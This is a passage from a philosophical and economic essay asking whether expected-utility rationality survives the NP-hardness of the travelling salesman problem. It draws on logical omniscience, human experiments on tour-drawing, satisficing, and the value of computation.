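If the agent is certain of the distances, p(D) is 1, and p(S) must be 1 as well. The derivation is just as short for sixty thousand cities as for five. Hawke, Özgün and Berto (2019) explain in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* that, in general, a theory that represents beliefs by a probability function represents the agent as fully believing every logical truth and every logical consequence of its evidence. This property is called logical omniscience, and real people don't have it. In one of the paper's examples, someone knows that 113 guests attended a ball but does not know that the number of guests is prime.

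Even a modest form of logical omniscience is enough to solve the TSP. By Cook's theorem, a computer can translate the claim that some tour is no longer than 18 into a logical formula. No such tour exists, so the formula is unsatisfiable, and its negation is a logical truth of the simplest kind. An agent that recognised every logical truth of this kind could answer every budget question and use the answers to construct a shortest tour.

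Savage pointed out in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. If the prize is €10 for naming a digit that nobody has computed, a random guess is worth €1. Computing the digit adds at most €9, so it is not worth doing if it costs €50. The axioms rule out this sensible reasoning because they require one of the ten digits to have probability 1 and the others 0. According to a draft that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that this would lead to a paradox, but he could not demonstrate it.

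In the same year Ian Hacking observed that the problem is entirely general and also concerns logical consequence. The salesman's case needs this wider version because the length of the shortest tour, unlike the digits of π, depends on a fact about the world, namely where the cities are. The salesman has learned that fact from the table, but he doesn't know the length of the shortest tour, which follows from it.

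A defender of the theory can reply that it describes what an agent could infer from its knowledge, whether or not it has done so. Hawke and colleagues object that drawing an inference can also destroy knowledge. In their example, a student named Beth knows a theorem because her tutor, whom she rightly trusts, told her. Her equally trustworthy professor has told her another theorem, which is false. When she works out that the two are inconsistent, she reasonably suspends her belief in the true one and so no longer knows it. Similarly, suppose a trusted colleague wrongly tells a salesman that no tour is shorter than 20. When the salesman adds up a tour and gets 19, he may start to doubt the table of distances. An ideal decider who was certain of the distances would have dismissed the colleague's claim immediately. So its beliefs are not always those a sensible person would reach by thinking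 for longer.

Other philosophers accept omniscience as a requirement. Smithies (2015) argues in *Ideal rationality and logical omniscience* that our ordinary judgements about who is rational are compatible with this requirement and even give a good reason to accept it. On his view, the salesman falls short of ideal rationality, as his uncertainty shows, and the axioms can stay as they are.

### What a calculation is worth

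An ideal decider will give something up for information about the world. Suppose there is a probability of one half that roadworks have increased the distance between B and D from 4 to 10. The tour A-B-D-C-E-A then has an expected length of (19 + 25)/2 = 22, which is shorter than any other tour's. The salesman could find out about the roadworks by phone. If the road is clear, he drives this tour of length 19. If there are roadworks, he avoids the road and drives a tour of length 23. His expected length with the call is (19 + 23)/2 = 21, so the call is worth one unit of distance.

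The value of a computation is likewise the expected utility of the best option after seeing the result, averaged over all possible results, minus the expected utility of the best option now, minus any utility lost by running the computation. For the ideal decider, the result of a computation from known distances has probability 1 before the computation starts, so conditioning on it changes none of the decider's probabilities. The best option and its expected utility stay the same, so the computation is worth exactly zero if running it loses no utility and less than zero otherwise.

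The same computation would shorten the bounded salesman's tour of length 23 by four units. Expected utility theory implies that he should drive the shortest tour, but it also wrongly implies that he has nothing to gain by looking for it. Savage's person who "would have to compute" the digit of π is in the same position, since an agent that satisfied the axioms would never compute anything. Theories that take the effort of thinking into account, such as I. J. Good's, therefore have to let the agent be uncertain about facts that already follow from what it knows.

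### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational" that the standard theory treats as one. Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving the agent's goals under the given conditions, however the agent chose it. Behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. The difference can't be seen when the right answer is obvious, as when someone can take either a quarter or a dime.

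The nearest-city rule shows the difference between substantive and procedural rationality. A salesman who starts from B and follows the rule gets a shortest tour, so his choice is substantively rational, though partly by luck. If he starts from A, the rule gives him the tour of length 23. That choice could still be procedurally rational if he had to leave within a minute and knew no better rule, but it is a mistake by the standard of expected utility, because at least one of the twelve tours is shorter.

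Simon thought the substantive approach suited problems such as finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals and the right number of calories. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve optimally with little effort, so an economist who assumes that people choose the cheapest diet isn't assuming an impossible computation. For the TSP, Simon thought it pointless to prescribe the best solution if no procedure could find it with an acceptable amount of effort. He concluded that a theory of rationality for such problems has to evaluate procedures instead of choices, and look for procedures that find good tours efficiently without requiring the best one.

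Simon's forecast that computers would never get beyond small instances was too pessimistic, and for many firms today, looking for the best tour may be the efficient procedure. But the distinction doesn't depend on the forecast. Whether a dispatcher should look for the best tour or settle for a good one depends on the instance, the solver and the time available, and a theory of substantive rationality includes none of them.

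### Ideals that need more than time

The ideal salesman differs from a real one only in speed. There are finitely many tours, so a computer with enough time can check every one and reach the same answer as the ideal salesman.

Other parts of ideal decision making are hard in a similar way. The rule of expected utility requires probabilities, and Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing them is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, which describe how the probabilities of many variables depend on one another. If a coin toss decides each variable in the formula "(x or y or not z) and (not x or not y or z)" from the NP-hardness proof, six of the eight combinations make the formula true, so its probability is 3/4. Even checking whether a formula's probability is above zero amounts to checking whether the formula is satisfiable, which can be hard for a large formula.

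Checking that one's probabilities obey the axioms is NP-hard too. Probabilities of 0.6 for rain, 0.6 for wind and 0.1 for both are plainly incoherent, because rain or wind would have a probability of 1.1. But if someone gives probability 1 to every clause in a long list, they are coherent exactly when all the clauses can be true together, which is the satisfiability problem again. Planning becomes harder still when an agent can observe only part of its surroundings, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. Even with a limited number of steps, finding the best plan is NP-hard. With no limit, no program can always determine whether any plan reaches a given expected utility.

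Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s as an ideal method of prediction, is also impossible for any program to carry out. The agent considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. A program that is L binary digits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra digit halves the weight. To predict the next digit of the data, the agent compares the total weight of the programs that continue with 0 and of those that continue with 1. Some programs run forever without producing any further output, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no method can identify all of them. A search through all tours ends after the last tour, but a computer approximating Solomonoff induction can always run more programs for longer. The total weight it has found will approach the correct value, but in general it cannot determine how much weight is still missing.

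AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, combines this kind of prediction with expected utility. It weights the programs that could be generating its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable because the prediction it uses is uncomputable. Full logical omniscience is also uncomputable, because no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (which includes phrases such as "for every number"), whether it is a logical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a result by Kelly and Schulte that rejecting every claim inconsistent with the evidence is unworkable even with unlimited computing resources.

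| Task of the ideal agent | What a computer needs to do it in every case |
|---|---|
| **Find the shortest spanning tree** | Polynomial time |
| **Find the shortest tour** | Finite time, exponential with every known method |
| **Find the best plan for a limited number of steps under partial observation** | Finite time, and at least as hard as the TSP |
| **Predict by Solomonoff induction, or act as AIXI does** | No program can do it exactly |

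One good argument against AIXI as a blueprint for a machine is that no computer could ever match it. That argument does not apply to the ideal salesman, because a computer could match him given enough time. A critic has to object instead that the computation would take too long.

### From NP-hardness to a limit on procedures

The NP-hardness of the TSP supports the following argument about that time:

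- An ideal decider that knows the distances and wants the shortest tour chooses a shortest tour in every instance.
- If a fixed procedure did the same in polynomial time, the budget question would be in P, and P would equal NP.
- P does not equal NP.
- Therefore no fixed polynomial-time procedure chooses a shortest tour in every instance.

The statement about the ideal decider is true by definition, and the reductions establish that a fast procedure would imply P = NP. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so the conclusion is as uncertain as the conjecture that they do.

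The argument rules out matching the ideal decider's choices in polynomial time on all instances, but a slower program can still match them. Given enough memory and time, Held and Karp's method chooses a shortest tour in every instance, just as an ideal decider does. For 60 cities, however, it would take about 130,000 years, which is too long to be useful to a salesman.

An agent may also avoid the difficulty if it meets only easy instances, such as cities on a circle. But hard instances remain even if every distance must be 1 or 2, or if the cities must be points in the plane. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time procedure fails to find a shortest tour in infinitely many instances. If one failed in only finitely many, we could store the correct tours for those and obtain a polynomial-time procedure that never fails.

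P ≠ NP does not by itself rule out a fast procedure that tosses coins and finds a shortest tour with a probability of at least one half in every instance. Twenty independent runs of such a procedure would have less than a one in a million chance of all failing, and the salesman could keep the best tour. He would not be certain that it was the shortest, as an ideal decider is, but his expected loss would be tiny. Ruling out such a procedure requires the stronger assumption that randomised polynomial-time methods cannot solve NP-complete problems either. Most complexity theorists believe this too, since they expect that randomness never saves more than a polynomial factor.

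Stored advice could get around the limit on fixed programs. Someone might spend centuries preparing a file for each input length in binary digits, the same file for all instances of that length, and a fast program could then look up what it needs. P ≠ NP does not exclude this, even if each file is only polynomially long. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that if such files existed, the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of ever broader classes built on NP, would stop growing at its second level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. A plain table of answers is not polynomially long. For 50 cities and distances of up to three digits, it would need 10^3675 entries, one for each way of filling in the 1,225 distances, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

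## Whether the ideal survives as a description or as a standard

The ideal decider can serve as a description of how people choose or as a standard for how they ought to choose. When people pick tours that are longer than necessary, that is evidence against the description but not against the standard, because they may be choosing badly. Critics of the standard rely instead on the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

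### Choosing as if one had calculated

Milton Friedman defended the ideal as a description in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges every angle exactly and calculates in a flash. Nobody believes that players do this, but the predictions work because someone who could not get roughly the same results in some other way would not be an expert. Friedman applied the same reasoning to firms. Firms that earn far less than they could are unlikely to stay in business, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course. Friedman judged a theory by its predictions, so it did not matter to him that managers never do the calculation.

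NP-hardness is no direct objection to this, since Friedman's managers don't have to calculate anything. But something has to bring their choices close to the best ones. The billiard player has practice, because he plays similar shots thousands of times and sees at once whether the ball drops. A driver who takes the tour of length 23 through the five cities learns its length, but not that a tour of length 19 was possible. Competition doesn't necessarily correct such errors either, because a haulage firm suffers only if its tours are longer than its rivals'. If every firm's tours are 2 per cent too long, none of them goes bankrupt for that reason.

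Practice and competition are also procedures. If they quickly led to the shortest tour on every map, and a computer could simulate them without too much slowdown, the simulation would be a fast method for solving an NP-hard problem.

Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, makes the more basic objection that the standard theory contains no model of computation, so one cannot even ask how long a choice takes. He quotes Richard Karp's remark that economists traditionally credit agents with universal computing power, and replies that even this is too generous to the theory. One of his examples is the habit of treating problems about whole numbers as a special case of linear programs. Simon's cheapest diet is easy to compute if the shopper can buy any fraction of a food, but problems of this kind are NP-hard if the food comes in whole tins.

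### What purchases can reveal

Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler apply the objection to the standard consumer in economics, who buys the best basket of goods she can afford. In *The Complexity of the Consumer Problem* (2021), they point out that finding this basket is NP-hard when goods come in whole units.

Suppose a shopper has €10. A lamp costs €6 and is worth 13 to her, and two books cost €5 each and are worth 10 each. If she could buy fractions, she would begin with the lamp, which gives the most value per euro, and spend the other €4 on four fifths of a book, for a total value of 21. If she has to buy whole goods, the lamp gives her only 13 and leaves €4 she can't use, while the two books give her 20. She has to compare combinations, and no known method finds the best one quickly for every list of prices and values. Gilboa and his co-authors think people probably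 use rules of thumb and imitate one another.

This example is a knapsack problem, and fast methods can find a basket whose value is within any chosen percentage of the best. So the consumer might still choose almost as if she had found the optimum, at least when the value of a basket is the sum of the values of the goods in it. If goods are useful only in certain combinations, even finding a roughly optimal basket can be NP-hard.

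Federico Echenique, Daniel Golovin and Adam Wierman offered economists a defence of the ideal in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011). Economists observe what a consumer buys at which prices, not her utilities. The paper proves that if any utility function explains a finite set of purchases as the best baskets she could afford, so does one that a computer can maximise in polynomial time. Purchases alone therefore can never show that a consumer must have solved a hard problem.

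The theorem relies on the economist's freedom to choose the goal after seeing the behaviour. Suppose we see a driver take the tour A-B-C-E-D-A, of length 23, and don't know what he wants. He may have wanted the shortest tour and failed to find it, or he may want the first leg to be as short as possible, then the second, and so on. In the second case, the nearest-city rule gives him what he wants with hardly any computation.

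This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that NP-hardness by itself refutes consumer theory. It doesn't help when we know the goal independently of the choices. A haulage firm pays for every kilometre, so a 23-kilometre route is not its best choice if a 19-kilometre route was possible, even if the longer route would suit some other goal. And even if a utility function that is easy to maximise fits all of a consumer's past purchases, it may not predict her next one.

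### Tours drawn by hand

Finding out how close people come to the best choice therefore takes experiments. In a letter of May 2000, which Velupillai reprints, Simon ordered the limits on choice from widest to narrowest. The widest excludes what no program can compute, the next what takes too long in the worst case, and the third what takes too long on average. The narrowest is the limit psychologists find when they test people. Simon thought that most of our decisions are too complex for us to solve exactly, and that economists should study what people do instead.

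In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked 45 people to draw the shortest tour through ten points, and 20 people to do the same with twenty points, in at most five minutes per problem. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) reports that these tours were on average 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest possible for ten points and 6.3 per cent longer for twenty. Tours made with the nearest-city rule, averaged over all starting points, were 6.0 and 11.5 per cent longer. At least one person found the shortest tour for each of the ten-point problems.

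People do less well on larger maps. When 103 people drew tours through the same 48 points, the average tour was almost 10 per cent longer than the best one that any of them found. When eight students drew tours through 100 points, the longest was more than twice as long as the shortest.

In *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) asked 40 people to find short tours of random maps with 10 to 120 points, with no time limit. Beyond 70 points, people's tours levelled off at about 11 per cent longer than those found by a search program. The program may not have found the shortest tours, so the true excess may be slightly larger. People took about 1.7 seconds more for each additional point, or three and a half minutes for 120 points. The researchers also timed five people tracing finished tours, so that they could subtract the time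 spent drawing. The remaining time still grew almost in proportion to the number of points. At that speed, people can't be comparing more than a tiny fraction of the possible tours.

Practice helps to some extent, as Friedman's defence requires. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* (Acuña and Parada, 2010), participants made repeated attempts with feedback, and their tours improved significantly. But after many attempts they grew worse at telling good connections from bad ones, as if they had run out of ideas. Drivers on real routes also seldom get this kind of feedback on how far they are from the optimum.

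### Why small maps flatter people

The average excess of 3.8 per cent is weaker support for Friedman than it may look, because people can use the layout of a map, and the TSP in general has no such layout. If the cities are points in the plane, the shortest tour visits those on the outer boundary in their order around it. People nearly always do this too. In the 1996 experiments, 449 of 455 tours followed the boundary order, and only 11 crossed themselves.

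When ten points are placed at random, the most common number on the boundary is six, according to Dry and colleagues. Of the 181,440 tours through ten points, only 3,024 visit those six in their order around the boundary, so someone who follows the boundary rules out more than 98 per cent of the tours before comparing any distances.

In *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) removed this help. The 24 participants saw ten cities on a screen, with the travel times between them, and had 90 seconds to build a tour by clicking on them. In one task, the times corresponded to distances between points in a plane, but the screen showed the cities in scrambled positions, and the participants knew this. In another, the times were random numbers. Participants earned up to a dollar per problem, depending on how close their tour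 came to the optimum.

| Cities | What people saw | People | Average length above the shortest tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | A map | 45 | 3.8% |
| **20** | A map | 20 | 6.3% |
| **80 to 120** | A map | 40 | About 11% |
| **10** | Distances from a map, with scrambled positions | 24 | At least 21% |
| **10** | Random distances | 24 | At least 43% |

Only about 4 per cent of the tours in each of the last two tasks were optimal. In *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems* (MacGregor, 2012), 20 people solved ten-point problems on ordinary maps, and in one group of problems 54 per cent of the tours were optimal or no more than 0.25 per cent longer. These maps had two almost equally short best tours, which made success easier, and the 90-second limit probably hurt Yadav's participants. But these differences probably don't explain the whole drop from 54 per cent to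 4, so part of people's apparent skill at the TSP is skill at reading maps.

Ten cities also have few enough tours for a computer to list them all, so a person who does well on such a map has not done well on a problem that is hard for computers. The larger maps were random points, which are much easier for solvers than the arrangements Hougardy and Zhong designed to be hard.

### Does computational difficulty predict human success?

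Yadav and colleagues used their tasks to test whether complexity theory predicts how well people do. They added a third NP-hard problem to the two kinds of tour, finding the fastest route between two cities without exceeding a limit on cost. Fast methods can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum for this problem, and their running time rises only moderately as the percentage falls. Tours in the plane are harder to approximate, and tours with arbitrary distances are harder still. The researchers predicted that people would do best on the route problem and worst on the tours with random distances.

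The results matched the prediction. The shortest possible time was on average 87 per cent of the submitted time for routes, 83 per cent for tours with plane distances and 69 per cent for tours with random distances. People found the optimum in 56 per cent of their attempts at the route problem. The two kinds of tour did not differ in how often people found the exact optimum, which fits with both being NP-hard to solve exactly.

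The results fit the theory, but they don't show that approximation classes are the reason. Those classes concern worst cases and how running time grows, while every instance here had ten cities. The route problem was also smaller, because the best route passed through only a few cities, while a tour had to include all ten. Random distances also vary more than plane distances, so mistakes lower the score more. The researchers calculated that tours picked at random would score 55 per cent with plane distances and 37 per cent with random ones. People closed about 61 per cent of the gap between a random tour and the optimum with plane distances, and 51 per cent with random ones. That difference still needs explaining, but it is smaller than the difference in raw scores.

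A more direct approach is to measure the difficulty of single instances. In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues did this for yes-or-no versions of the TSP, the knapsack problem and satisfiability. Their measures predicted both how long people took and how often they were right. In the five-city example, difficulty depends on the budget. No tour is longer than 29, so the answer is obviously yes for any budget of 29 or more. The five shortest distances add up to 16, so the answer is obviously no for any budget of 15 or less. The hard questions have budgets in between, near the length of the shortest tour. For random instances, budgets near that length generally make the question hard for computers too.

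*Harnessing Computational Complexity Theory to Model Human Decision‐making and Cognition* argues that complexity theory can help explain what makes a task demanding for people. If that is right, Friedman's "as if" holds only under certain conditions. People choose nearly as an ideal decider would when the instance is small or easy, or when they have practised a lot with useful feedback. A haulage firm with a good solver often does too, but a person given 90 seconds and a table of 45 random numbers does not.

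### Ought implies can

Defenders of the ideal can concede all this and say that the ideal is a standard, not a description. Suppose a driver has the table of distances for the five cities and must leave in ten minutes. He tries several tours in that time and drives the best one he finds, A-D-B-C-E-A, which has length 20. The shortest tour has length 19. Has he done anything wrong?

One way to clear him is the following argument:

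- If drivers ought to choose the shortest tour in every instance, they can do so.
- No driver can do so.
- Therefore it is not true that drivers ought to choose the shortest tour in every instance.

The first premise applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". The principle is plausible when we give advice or assign blame, since telling someone to do the impossible is pointless and blaming him for failing is unfair. It is less plausible for other uses of "ought". Someone who promised to repay a loan on Friday and gambled the money away on Thursday arguably still ought to repay it on Friday. Richard Feldman argues in *The Ethics of Belief* (2000) that teachers ought to explain things clearly, even though incompetent ones may be unable to. Here "ought" describes what it is to do the job well. If the ideal decider is a standard in this sense, the first premise fails.

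The second premise depends on what "can" means. The driver is always physically able to drive the shortest tour, and he might even pick it by luck, but he has no reliable way to identify it before he has to leave. If "can" requires a reliable way, the premise is true, though NP-hardness is not what makes it true for him. Nobody can find the shortest spanning tree for a million cities by hand in ten minutes either, although that problem is easy for a computer. With a solver, the driver can find the shortest tour for most maps he will ever see. NP-hardness matters because it suggests that no future program will find the shortest tour in time for every map.

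The conclusion also does little to excuse the driver this morning. A proofreader cannot catch every error in a thousand-page book, but he could have caught any one of the errors he missed. Similarly, nobody can find the shortest tour in every instance, but this driver might have found it in this one if he had tried one more tour. To excuse him, we need a premise about his own situation, not just a theorem about the worst case.

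Even if the argument shows that the driver has no duty to find the shortest tour every time, his tour is still one unit longer than the shortest one.

### Grading without commanding

A standard can still be used to evaluate choices even if nobody is required to meet it. David Christensen, in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), compares ideal rationality to ideal chess. Garry Kasparov was an excellent player but did not play perfectly, and we understand what perfect play means even though no human being could achieve it. On this view, the driver falls short of perfect rationality but may still have done as well as anyone could expect.

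Smithies defends a similar view. According to Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018), Smithies thinks that the logical facts themselves give us justification to believe every logical truth, although we often cannot form the belief in a justified way. This suggests that the driver had justification to believe that the distances in the table allow no tour shorter than 19, whether or not he could have worked it out in time. In *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), Jennifer Carr distinguishes evaluations that set aside human limits from those that most people can usually satisfy, and argues that the first kind is still worth studying.

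A standard of this kind is useful. The psychologists needed to know the optimum to say that a tour was 3.8 per cent too long. For large maps, however, the optimum may be unknown, as it was for fourteen months with Helsgaun's tour of Sweden.

It is also unclear what it means to come as close to the ideal as one can. Five tours share three of their five connections with the shortest tour, and their lengths range from 20 to 25. A driver who copied most of the shortest tour could end up with any of them. He wants a short tour, whether or not it resembles the shortest one.

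### Is a faster calculator more rational?

Christensen also gives a positive argument that rationality, taken to its limit, includes logical omniscience. In his example, Kelly and Cherry both believe that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger. Kelly also believes that she is near one but fails to conclude that she is in danger, which is irrational. Cherry does not conclude that Kelly is in danger either, but she is not irrational, because she has no idea where Kelly is. Christensen infers that overlooking what follows from one's beliefs is a rational failure, unlike ignorance of ordinary facts, and that someone who eliminated all such failures would be logically omniscient.

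A related argument starts from the modest idea that a rational person takes every simple logical step. In first-order logic, every consequence of a person's beliefs can be reached by a series of simple steps, so anyone who fails to believe one of these consequences has failed to take a simple step somewhere.

Dogramaci rejects both arguments, and with them the common practice of keeping the probability axioms as a requirement on "ideally rational" people only. He distinguishes two meanings of the phrase. In the first, it belongs to an idealized theory that ignores limits on memory and speed, as a physicist ignores friction. This makes the theory simpler but gives us no reason to believe its absurd consequences. In the second, the ideally rational person obeys every norm of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited speed, because he thinks "Calculate faster!"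 is not a norm of rationality and that a person who obeyed it perfectly would only be an ideally fast calculator.

Dogramaci explains Kelly's mistake with a proposal from Gilbert Harman's *Change in View* (1986). Harman advised against cluttering one's mind with pointless inferences, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". But if you are interested in a question, or ought to be, and you recognise that the answer follows from what you believe, you have to accept it. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, and the inference takes one step. Most people have no such interest in Fermat's theorem. Dogramaci uses the same idea against the chess comparison, because a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a believer can often have no opinion.

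This last reply works less well for the salesman than for the believer. Like the chess player, the salesman has to choose, and he is obviously interested in which tour is shortest. If Dogramaci's view excuses him, it is because the answer is not a simple consequence of the distances and he does not recognise it as a consequence.

That excuse seems sound, because taking simple steps is easier than knowing which ones to take. The proof that no tour is shorter than 19 needed five numbers and ten comparisons. The driver could make all ten, but he doesn't know which five numbers to try, and most choices don't give a useful proof. The argument from simple steps leaves out this search, which is the main source of difficulty in the TSP.

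### Standards that fit human limits

Other philosophers build the limits into the standard. Christopher Cherniak, in *Minimal Rationality* (1986), requires an agent to make some, but not all, of the useful inferences from its beliefs. To show that nobody could check all their beliefs for consistency, he considered a truth table for 138 independent statements. A computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would not finish in 20 billion years. This example rules out only the truth-table method, just as counting tours rules out only checking every tour. The claim that other methods would fail too has to rest on the theory of NP-completeness.

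Anyone who defends such a standard has to decide which limits count, a problem Christensen and Smithies don't have. The driver had ten minutes and a pencil. Should we also make allowances if he was tired, or bad at addition, or forgot that he had a solver on his phone? If every limit counts, nobody who does what he is capable of at that moment is irrational, and if none counts, we are back with the ideal. Kelly's case raises the same difficulty. She is irrational for missing a single step, but it is hard to say how many steps there must be before missing one becomes excusable.

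In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2024), David Thorstad answers critics, including Carr, who think that bounded standards depend too much on context, convention or ordinary language. He adopts the theories of bounded rationality that cognitive scientists already use. This won't produce a sharp line between excusable and inexcusable failures, but many useful distinctions are vague, and the driver who used his ten minutes well is a clear case of excusable failure.

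The driver's choice was mistaken but not irrational. He wanted the shortest tour, and the distances he had imply that a shorter one exists, but he searched in a sensible way and took the best tour he found. Christensen could still call him less than perfectly rational, but he lacked time or speed, and a faster computer would not have made him a more rational person.

A driver can also choose irrationally without being mistaken about the route, as when he picks a tour with his eyes closed and happens to get the one of length 19. Now suppose that a colleague hands the first driver the tour A-B-D-C-E-A just before he leaves. Adding up its five distances takes ten seconds. If he has the time but drives the 20-unit tour without checking, he is both mistaken and irrational, although his route and the table of distances are the same as before.

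## Deciding when to stop computing

The driver with ten minutes did not have to decide how long to search, because his departure time was fixed. More often, a driver can leave later but the delay has drawbacks, so he has to weigh a shorter tour against the time it takes to find one. Herbert Simon's 1955 model replaces this weighing with a simpler rule. The driver chooses a tour length that would satisfy him, called his aspiration level. He then looks at tours one at a time and takes the first that is no longer than this length. Simon named this satisficing.

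### Where the aspiration level comes from

In the five-city example, a driver who accepts any tour of length 23 or less can take the one that the nearest-city rule gives him from A. If his limit is 20, only two of the twelve tours are short enough. If his limit is 18, he would search forever unless he could prove that no tour is shorter than 19.

Satisficing alone therefore does not avoid NP-hardness. Deciding whether any tour meets a level of L is the budget question, which is NP-complete. Satisficing saves computation only if the level is generous. When distances satisfy the triangle inequality, Christofides and Serdyukov's method quickly reaches any level of at least 1.5 times the shortest length, but unless P equals NP, no fast method can always reach levels only slightly above the shortest length.

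In Simon's account, the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are not. A driver who starts at 19 and accepts a tour one unit longer after each failure will stop by the eleventh tour, because no tour is longer than 29. He still has to decide how quickly to lower the level, and that decision affects which tour he accepts.

Economists often prefer to derive the level from the loss that searching causes. Suppose the driver picks tours at random from all twelve, with repeats allowed, and trying a tour is as bad as driving 0.75 units.

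| Aspiration level | Tours tried, on average | Average length of the tour taken | Cost of searching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 1.2 | 23.1 | 0.9 | 24.0 |
| **24** | 1.7 | 22.3 | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| **23** | 2.4 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 23.4 |
| **20** | 6 | 19.5 | 4.5 | 24.0 |
| **19** | 12 | 19 | 9 | 28.0 |

The best level is 23. If he has a tour of length 24, trying another shortens his route by 1 unit on average, which is more than the 0.75 units he loses by trying it. If he has one of length 23, the average gain is only 7/12, or about 0.58, so he should stop.

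This driver behaves exactly like a satisficer with a level of 23, but he is maximising. To do that, he needs to know how the lengths of the tours are distributed, which a real driver seldom knows. He also needs a rate of exchange between time and distance, which a satisficer can do without. In Reinhard Selten's version of the theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each goal has its own level, so a driver might ask for a tour of at most 22 units that also gets him home by noon.

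Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, prefer to define bounded rationality as optimisation with limited knowledge and computing resources. They find looser definitions uninteresting unless these constrain the quality of decisions in some way. That is a fair complaint about a satisficer who may choose any level, since every tour would be acceptable at a level of 29. Even Simon wrote in 1958 that the global problem is to find the best decision "net of computational costs" (quoted in Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001, *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*).

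### The value of one more computation

The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort. He later distinguished Type I rationality, which means maximising expected utility without counting that time and effort, from Type II rationality, which counts them. By the second standard, a sloppy method can be better than a careful one. The psychologist Amos Tversky made this point in 1969 about methods of comparison that sometimes lead a person to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These methods violate the axioms of expected utility, but may still be the better choice once the effort of using a consistent method is counted.

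Eric Horvitz and, in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned Good's idea into a rule for choosing single computations. Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to carry out. The value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[u(after c)] − E[u(now)] − cost(c)

Here u(now) is the utility of the option the agent would take if it stopped immediately, and u(after c) is the utility of the option it would take after seeing the result of c. E is the expected value given the agent's beliefs before it computes anything. For an ideal decider, the first two terms are always equal. For a bounded agent, they differ only if the result might change its choice, so a calculation that would lead to the same tour whatever the result is not worth even a little time.

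The agent should continue computing as long as some computation or series of computations has a positive value. The exact value is hard to find because it depends on what the agent will do with the result, including every later decision about whether to continue.

### Replacing two connections at a time

A common way to improve a tour is to remove two connections and rejoin the two pieces the other way round. With five cities, each tour allows five such exchanges, because the two connections must not share a city. In each sweep, the driver tries all five and makes the one that shortens the tour most, if any does. Suppose he starts with the nearest-city tour from A and counts each sweep as equivalent to 2 extra units of driving.

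| Sweeps | Tour | Length | Cost of computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | A-B-C-E-D-A | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| **1** | A-D-B-C-E-A | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| **2** | A-B-D-C-E-A | 19 | 4 | 23 |
| **3** | A-B-D-C-E-A | 19 | 6 | 25 |

The first sweep replaces AB and DE (combined length 11) with AE and BD (combined length 8). The second replaces AD and BC with AB and CD, saving 1 unit. The third finds no improvement. In hindsight, the driver should have stopped after the first sweep, even though the tour was not yet the shortest.

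The driver cannot use this table to decide, because he would have to do the sweeps to fill it in. Before each sweep, he has to estimate how much it will save. Three of the twelve tours have length 23. A sweep turns one of them into a tour of length 20 and the other two into the tour of length 19. If the driver knew this, but not which of the three he had, he would expect a sweep to save (3 + 4 + 4)/3, or about 3.7 units. A sweep takes 2 units, so its value would be about 1.7 and he should do it. From the tour of length 20, a sweep saves only 1 unit, so its value is −1 and he should leave.

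These expectations are exact because they come from a complete list of tours. A real driver would have to estimate them from other maps, and he would still need a reason to expect the same results on this one.

### Programs that can be interrupted

Two-edge exchange is an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has an answer ready whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve the longer it runs. Held and Karp's method is not an anytime algorithm, because it produces no tour until its table is complete. However, Boddy showed in *Anytime Problem Solving Using Dynamic Programming* (1991) that dynamic programming, the technique behind their method, can be made into an anytime method for the TSP.

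Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who developed the idea in the late 1980s, describe such a program by its performance profile, the solution quality to expect after each amount of running time. If the driver starts from one of the twelve tours at random, the average length is 24 before the first sweep, 20 after it, 19.1 after the second and 19 after the third. Adding 2 units for each sweep gives average totals of 24, 22, 23.1 and 25. So if he has to fix the number of sweeps in advance, he should make one sweep.

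He does better if he checks the tour's length before each sweep and continues only if it is over 20. He then leaves at once, without a sweep, if his starting tour has length 19 or 20. If it has length 28 or 29, the first sweep shortens it to 23, and a second is worthwhile. His average total falls from 22 to 21.5.

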